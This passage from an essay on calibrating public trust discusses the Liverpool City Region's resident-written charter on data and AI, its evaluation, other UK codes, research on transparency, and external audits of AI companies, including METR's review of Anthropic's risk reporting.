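|---|---|---|
| A clear commitment | The company will use the records only for the tool | Patients assume limits that the company never agreed to |
| A record of conduct | A log of who used the records, and why | Patients can judge only the promise, so they may trust whoever writes the best one |
| An independent comparison | An outside auditor checks the log against the promise | The company judges itself, and hidden breaches do not lower trust |
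| A consequence | The company loses access to the records | Breaches continue, and people who notice may stop believing any such promise |

The patient also has to hear the result of the audit, or rely on someone who has. An unpublished audit may improve the company's behaviour, but it cannot help her decide how far to trust the company.

Suppose a reader thinks there is an 80% chance that a company is honest, or odds of 4:1. If honest and dishonest companies are equally likely to publish a promise of good practice, reading the promise should not change her mind. Suppose instead that an auditor passes 95% of honest companies and 30% of dishonest ones. A pass then raises the odds to about 12.7:1, or 93%, and a fail lowers them to about 0.29:1, or 22%. But if the company audits itself and would pass whatever it had done, a pass leaves the chance at 80%.

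Penalties can also make a company behave better. If it could earn £1 million by selling the records, with a 10% chance of being caught and a £5 million penalty, the expected penalty is £500,000, so selling pays. If regular audits raise the chance of being caught to 30%, the expected penalty is £1.5 million and selling no longer pays. Some companies would keep their word without the threat of a penalty, but patients can't easily tell which ones.

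### The Liverpool charter

Residents of the Liverpool City Region, in north-west England, wrote the principles themselves. In March 2025, the local NHS, the University of Liverpool and the Combined Authority (a regional government led by a mayor) convened a residents' assembly to decide what trustworthy and beneficial uses of data and AI would look like. The Civic Data Cooperative, a university project funded by the Combined Authority, ran the assembly. Emily Rempel was one of the organisers.

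The organisers invited 21,000 randomly chosen households. According to Data into Action, 523 people applied, about one for every 40 invitations, and 59 took part. The organisers chose the participants to reflect the region's mix of ages, ethnic groups, education and other characteristics. They had the least success recruiting people who had never heard of AI. Only five such people applied, and four of them later declined.

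Members spent two days learning about data and AI and two days discussing principles. On the last day, the chair reduced their proposals to 22 by merging similar ones. *Residents’ Assembly on Data and AI Innovation Evaluation* (Beckett and Fryer-Smith, 2025) puts the original number at about 80, while *From the people, for the community* (Emily Rempel, 2025) puts it at 60. Members then ranked the 22 in an anonymous vote, and the organisers took the top 12 forward. These became 11 after further comments from residents and the organisations involved.

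Some members did not understand how the chair had shortened the list, and members at one table were frustrated after spending a long time on their wording. Beckett and Fryer-Smith suspect that people may have voted for principles they had helped to write rather than those they thought most important. But only one of the 31 members who answered the final survey was unhappy with the result.

Some of the principles are easy to check. The Civic Data Cooperative's *Liverpool City Region Community Charter on Data and AI* requires organisations that sign it to:

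- describe their data and AI projects, including risks and outcomes, in a public register written in plain English
- name who is responsible for each project, and whom to contact to challenge an algorithm's decision
- always let people opt out of data sharing and AI use
- accept a review at least every two years by people independent of the signatories, with residents involved

Projects that follow the principles are to receive a kitemark, a stamp of approval they could lose if they fail to report their risks. On paper, the charter thus provides for a commitment, a record, an independent comparison and a consequence.

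Other principles are too broad to check. The one on benefit calls for using data and AI for the good of the community, and its notes count anything from more efficient services to saving lives, so almost any project could pass. Members also discussed limiting the use of data to the purpose it was collected for, but the final text does not state this explicitly. The charter does require signatories to obey data protection law, which restricts new uses of data. An explicit limit would still have been useful, because uncertainty about purposes caused much of the damage in care.data and at the Royal Free.

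### What happened to the members' own trust

Beckett and Fryer-Smith evaluated the assembly for the Civic Data Cooperative, using surveys, interviews and observations. They judged it a success and found that members had become more positive about AI. The table shows how members rated AI's overall effect on society, from 0 (very negative) to 10 (very positive), excluding those who answered "don't know".

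| Rating | Before the assembly | After the assembly |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 3 | 1 | 3 |
| 4 to 7 | 25 | 14 |
| 8 to 10 | 10 | 28 |

Beckett and Fryer-Smith describe the group as "more polarised". Both the positive and negative ends grew, but most of the movement was towards the positive end. Of the 28 people they could follow individually, fourteen became more positive, three became more negative and five stayed the same. The other six had started without an opinion.

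This was not necessarily an improvement in calibration, because members' confidence may have grown faster than their understanding. Looking back, 35 of 52 members rated their knowledge of AI before the assembly as 1 or 2 out of 5, and none rated their knowledge at the end that low. But when the evaluators asked members to explain what AI was, only about seven of 31 gave a reasonable definition.

They had also heard more about benefits than about harms. On the first day, the organisations that would later sign the charter presented their own work. On the second, only half the tables discussed harms in any depth, and the more controversial uses of AI did not come up until the third day. At least one facilitator encouraged a table to take a positive attitude. One member said it felt "almost like trying to convince us", though another found the second day neutral. Emily Rempel acknowledges this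 positive bias. Some members had probably been too afraid of AI, and one admitted having "demonised" it, but the evaluation can't separate people who corrected a mistaken fear from people who had heard one side first.

Members' views of the charter itself look better calibrated. Twenty-five of the 31 who completed the final survey believed it would have an impact, but some doubted that organisations would follow it and asked who would monitor them. One member thought it could not be enforced without concrete targets. Another feared it would become a tick-box list of platitudes unless organisations also trained their staff.

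Beckett and Fryer-Smith had similar doubts. They thought it unlikely that anyone would police the signatories, and suggested treating a signature as a pledge to try. They also saw early signs that some organisations might follow only the parts they liked. Their evaluation ended when the charter came out in July 2025, before anyone could measure its effect on the organisations' conduct or on public trust. They recommended looking again after 12 to 18 months.

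They also suggested that the best measure of success might be the absence of uses that worry the public. This is risky, because people can't worry about uses they have never heard of. Few members had known how local public bodies were already using data. The public was also quiet about the Royal Free's arrangement with DeepMind until a magazine revealed how much data was involved.

### What the signatories have done since

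All three conveners signed the charter and, according to the University of Liverpool's *Liverpool City Region Community Data and AI Charter*, have committed to using it when they approve and set up large projects. The Civic Data Cooperative's *Launching LCR Data and AI Charter* reports that, at the launch on 3 July 2025, the Combined Authority's cabinet member for innovation said the Authority had already begun to use the principles.

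The *Liverpool City Region Community Data and AI Charter guide for data professionals*, from the Civic Data Cooperative, also gives signatories a form on which project teams state who could be harmed, who will correct the algorithm and how people can appeal. These are good questions, and the guide describes reporting in a public register as mandatory. But the teams fill in the form themselves, so it records their answers without an independent check.

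The local NHS publishes a list of projects, Data into Action's *Data Sharing Register 2024*, which gives each project's purpose, the organisation that asked for the data, the kind of data and whether it identifies patients. A resident can learn, for example, that the NHS and police analyse hospital visits related to violence, and that youth workers can follow up the resulting alerts. Another project will use health data to score the risk of fire in people's homes, without giving the fire service any identifiable records.

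The list has no columns for risks, outcomes or the use of AI, all of which the charter requires signatories to report, so a reader can't tell whether a fire score comes from AI or from a simple points system. Residents therefore can't use the list to check whether a project meets the charter's standards. The gaps are not breaches, since most of these projects began before the charter.

A newer project would make a good test. *The Sefton ‘hokey cokey’, a New Brighton arrest and an AI lord* (Rand, 2026) reports that the Combined Authority is extending an AI learning platform to 20 secondary schools and more than 3,000 pupils, after a pilot in primary schools. The platform's maker says pupils' assessment results improved by an average of 10%, while the Combined Authority says 12%. A full register entry would let parents see where these figures come from, what the risks are and who is responsible.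 Rand's report doesn't establish whether the Combined Authority applied the charter to the project.

The mayor has also appointed a 15-member AI task force (Hodgson, 2026, *Metro Mayor unveils region’s ‘exceptional’ AI task force*). Its role is to help shape the region's ambition to lead the world in "AI for Good", which is different from checking whether the signatories keep their promises.

The independent review isn't due until July 2027, two years after the launch, but it's unclear who will organise it. The University of Liverpool says in *Civic Data Cooperative (CDC)* that the cooperative's funding ends in 2026 and that its work will continue through Civic Health Innovation Labs, the part of the university that signed the charter. The university says the charter will remain central to this work. Under the charter's rules, however, a signatory can't carry out the review.

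The organisers call the charter an "actionable social license", a phrase Emily Rempel (2026) uses in the subtitle of *The Community Charter on Data and AI*. That is a large claim, because fifty-nine people cannot give or withdraw consent for the 2.6 million whom the local NHS serves, though they can set out reasonable terms for it. Whether the wider public accepts those terms will depend on what the signatories do.

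### Codes with and without an enforcer

Other British sets of principles differ from the charter mainly in who checks them.

| Principles | Who shaped them | Who checks | Consequence of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liverpool charter (2025) | 59 residents | An independent reviewer, not yet named | Possible loss of a kitemark |
| Data Science Ethical Framework (2016) | The government, with a public dialogue | Project teams themselves | None beyond existing law |
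| Code of Practice for Statistics | The statistics regulator | The same regulator | Loss of official accreditation |
| Ada Lovelace Institute's pandemic principles (2020) | Members of the public and the institute | Nobody, though they call for independent review | None beyond existing law |

The British government wrote the Data Science Ethical Framework for civil servants. Its principles included starting with a clear public benefit and using the least intrusive data that would do the job. In the public dialogue that informed it, run by Ipsos MORI, people judged projects case by case and gave a lot of weight to public benefit. Civil servants applied the framework to their own projects, and a later version included a scale from 0 to 5 for scoring themselves. The Liverpool residents wanted similar things, plus an outside review.

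In *Confidence in a crisis?* (2020), the Ada Lovelace Institute set out what the public would need from a COVID-19 contact-tracing app, including published evidence, independent review, clear limits on data use and protection for vulnerable groups. The Institute used these principles to put pressure on the government, which had not agreed to follow them.

The statistics code is the only one of the four with a regulator that has legal powers to assess compliance. In January 2014 the UK Statistics Authority withdrew its badge of approval from police-recorded crime figures in England and Wales because of doubts about how reliably officers recorded crimes. That November, the police inspectorate estimated that forces had failed to record about 19% of the crimes reported to them. The withdrawal gave readers good reason to trust these figures less, without casting doubt on every other official statistic.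 A code can help people calibrate their trust in this way, although its enforcer may have to damage trust to do so.

### Does openness raise trust or sharpen it?

Most sets of principles include openness, and organisations often hope it will make people trust them more. The experimental evidence is mixed. *The Effect of Transparency on Trust in Government* (Grimmelikhuijsen, Porumbescu and colleagues, 2013) compared the Netherlands and South Korea and found that openness had a weak and sometimes negative effect on trust.

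Openness can also affect trust and acceptance differently. The title of a 2021 paper by Petersen, Bor and colleagues gives its main result: *Transparent communication about negative features of COVID-19 vaccines decreases acceptance but increases trust*. In their experiment with more than 13,000 people in Denmark and the United States, vague reassurance did not increase acceptance, and it reduced trust in health authorities. *Transparent communication of evidence does not undermine public trust in evidence* (Kerr, Schneider and colleagues, 2022) compared balanced and persuasive messages about nuclear power. People rated the balanced message as more trustworthy, but those who read the persuasive one supported nuclear power more. An organisation that wants approval may therefore be tempted to choose the less trusted message.

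To judge whether openness improves calibration, researchers should measure whether it helps people distinguish trustworthy organisations from untrustworthy ones, rather than its effect on average trust. Suppose people who know little about two hospitals rate both at 60 out of 100 for trust. Both hospitals then publish honest records of how they have handled patients' data. Trust in the careful hospital rises to 70, and trust in the careless one falls to 35. Average trust has fallen from 60 to 52.5, so researchers who looked only at the average might conclude that openness damages trust. But people now trust the careful hospital 35 points more than the careless one, when before they trusted both equally.

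To detect this, researchers would have to vary how well an organisation behaves as well as how open it is. Schneider, Freeman and colleagues (2021) came close to this in *The effects of quality of evidence communication on perception of public health information about COVID-19*. They told some people that the evidence behind a piece of health advice was high quality and others that it was low quality. The second group trusted the information less, as they should. But the researchers supplied a simple and accurate label. An organisation writing about itself might not, and a resident reading a long register would have to judge the quality herself.

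O'Neill also raised an objection to transparency in her Reith Lectures. She argued that openness removes secrecy, but that deception does more damage to trust, and an organisation can publish a great deal and still mislead people. She thought openness might even encourage deception, because people who know their words will become public may leave out awkward facts or write evasively. For example, if a hospital requires staff to publish every risk they identify, some may identify fewer risks.

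O'Neill's argument is a good reason not to rely on a register alone. But secrecy can also protect deception, and it is hard to see how patients could have learned about the Royal Free's arrangement if nobody had published anything. The risk is smaller if an auditor can compare the public record with internal documents, because staff who leave something out may be caught. O'Neill also worried about badly designed audits, arguing that organisations chase whatever inspectors measure, which is often what is easiest to count. A reviewer in Liverpool who only counted completed forms would encourage signatories to fill in more forms, regardless of what they did with people's data.

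### Are voluntary principles just public relations?

Critics of voluntary principles argue that organisations use them to improve their image and to persuade governments that regulation is unnecessary, a practice some call "ethics washing". An organisation that writes its own principles can choose ones it already meets or ones too vague to break. It can also publicise its principles and later stop following them without saying so.

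Published promises can still do some good even if a company makes them for the wrong reasons. Journalists and staff can quote them when the company breaks them, and sometimes a regulator can act. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission can treat a broken privacy promise as deception. It reached a settlement with Facebook over such promises in 2012, and in 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion for violating that settlement. The promises mattered in this case because an authority could investigate and impose a penalty.

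Knowles and Richards (2021), in *The Sanction of Authority*, argue that public trust in AI depends on authorities of this kind. They point out that most research on trust in AI concerns people who choose to use a particular system and can learn how well it works. Members of the public often don't know that an AI system is making decisions about them, can't assess it and can't refuse it. They therefore have to judge AI as an institution, by which Knowles and Richards mean the whole arrangement of rules, regulators and companies.

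Knowles and Richards draw on the sociologist Anthony Giddens to explain what such an institution needs. It needs shared signs of trustworthiness, such as a certificate that always means the same thing. It needs norms, which lose their legitimacy if people break them without punishment. It also needs people with the power to enforce those norms, and checks on how they use that power. Knowles and Richards think ethical principles help state the norms but rarely specify what following them would involve. They also think trust would fall if many organisations certified themselves.

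Knowles and Richards argue that detailed documents about an AI system are mainly for expert auditors, who could use them to decide whether it is safe and fair. The public would need to see that auditors exist, have power and remove harmful systems. Knowles and Richards even argue that explaining to the public how an AI system works could reduce trust, because it implies that people have to protect themselves.

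Much of this is convincing. People take medicines without reading the clinical trials because they expect a regulator to have done so. The surveys described earlier also found that most people in Britain want strict rules for AI. The theory also explains why a public register can be worth having even if hardly any residents read it, since reviewers, journalists and patients' groups can read it.

However, Knowles and Richards do not test their theory, and it moves the problem of calibration from the company to the auditor. If people trust every approved system because a regulator exists, their trust is close to blanket trust in the regulator. Auditors can fail, particularly when the companies they check also pay them. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen approved the accounts of Enron, an American energy company and one of its largest clients, before Enron's accounting fraud came to light in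 2001. People therefore also need evidence about auditors, such as how often they find problems and who can dismiss them.

Under the charter, residents would be able to read the register themselves and also rely on an independent reviewer. This combination seems better than either alone, provided that somebody appoints the reviewer.

### The AI companies and their auditors

Reuters (2026), in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, reported on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December and to set up internal safety teams. The deadline puts into practice voluntary commitments signed with President Trump in September.

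The pledge could provide the independent comparison that most company principles lack. But minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors. Until then, auditors will have no common standard to apply. The companies will also choose their own auditors. How much the audits should affect public trust will depend on what the auditors can see, whether they can publish negative findings, and what happens to a company that fails an audit.

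An outside check can challenge what a company reports about itself. Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, and the company publishes reports on the risks of its models. METR, an independent organisation that tests AI systems, examined internal data for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. It estimated that on well-specified tasks, Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, probably in large part because AI was helping with the research. In a separate review, METR said the company's August risk report had understated this acceleration.

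Someone who had relied on the August report would have underestimated how fast Anthropic was progressing. The company had made a commitment and published a record, but it took an outsider with access to internal data to show that the record was misleading on this point. This supports O'Neill's view that publishing information is not enough, and Knowles and Richards's view that the public needs experts to check it.

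It's less clear that the finding had consequences. On 10 November, days after METR's assessment, Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it had met the threshold. It said it based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed from current ones. METR's work may have influenced the decision, but the timing alone does not establish that. METR has no power to penalise a company.

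The public also can't fully check METR's conclusion. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. That may be a good reason, but readers have to take METR's word for what the evidence showed, and METR depended on Anthropic for access to it.

Readers should probably trust Anthropic's own risk reports somewhat less on this subject, and METR's assessments somewhat more, since METR was willing to criticise a company whose cooperation it needed. But the criticism doesn't show that Anthropic is less reliable than companies whose reports nobody has checked. An audit can expose faults only in a company that undergoes one, so if people punish those faults but ignore unaudited companies, they will give companies a reason to refuse audits. Compulsory audits would remove that incentive, because a company could no longer protect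 its reputation by refusing.
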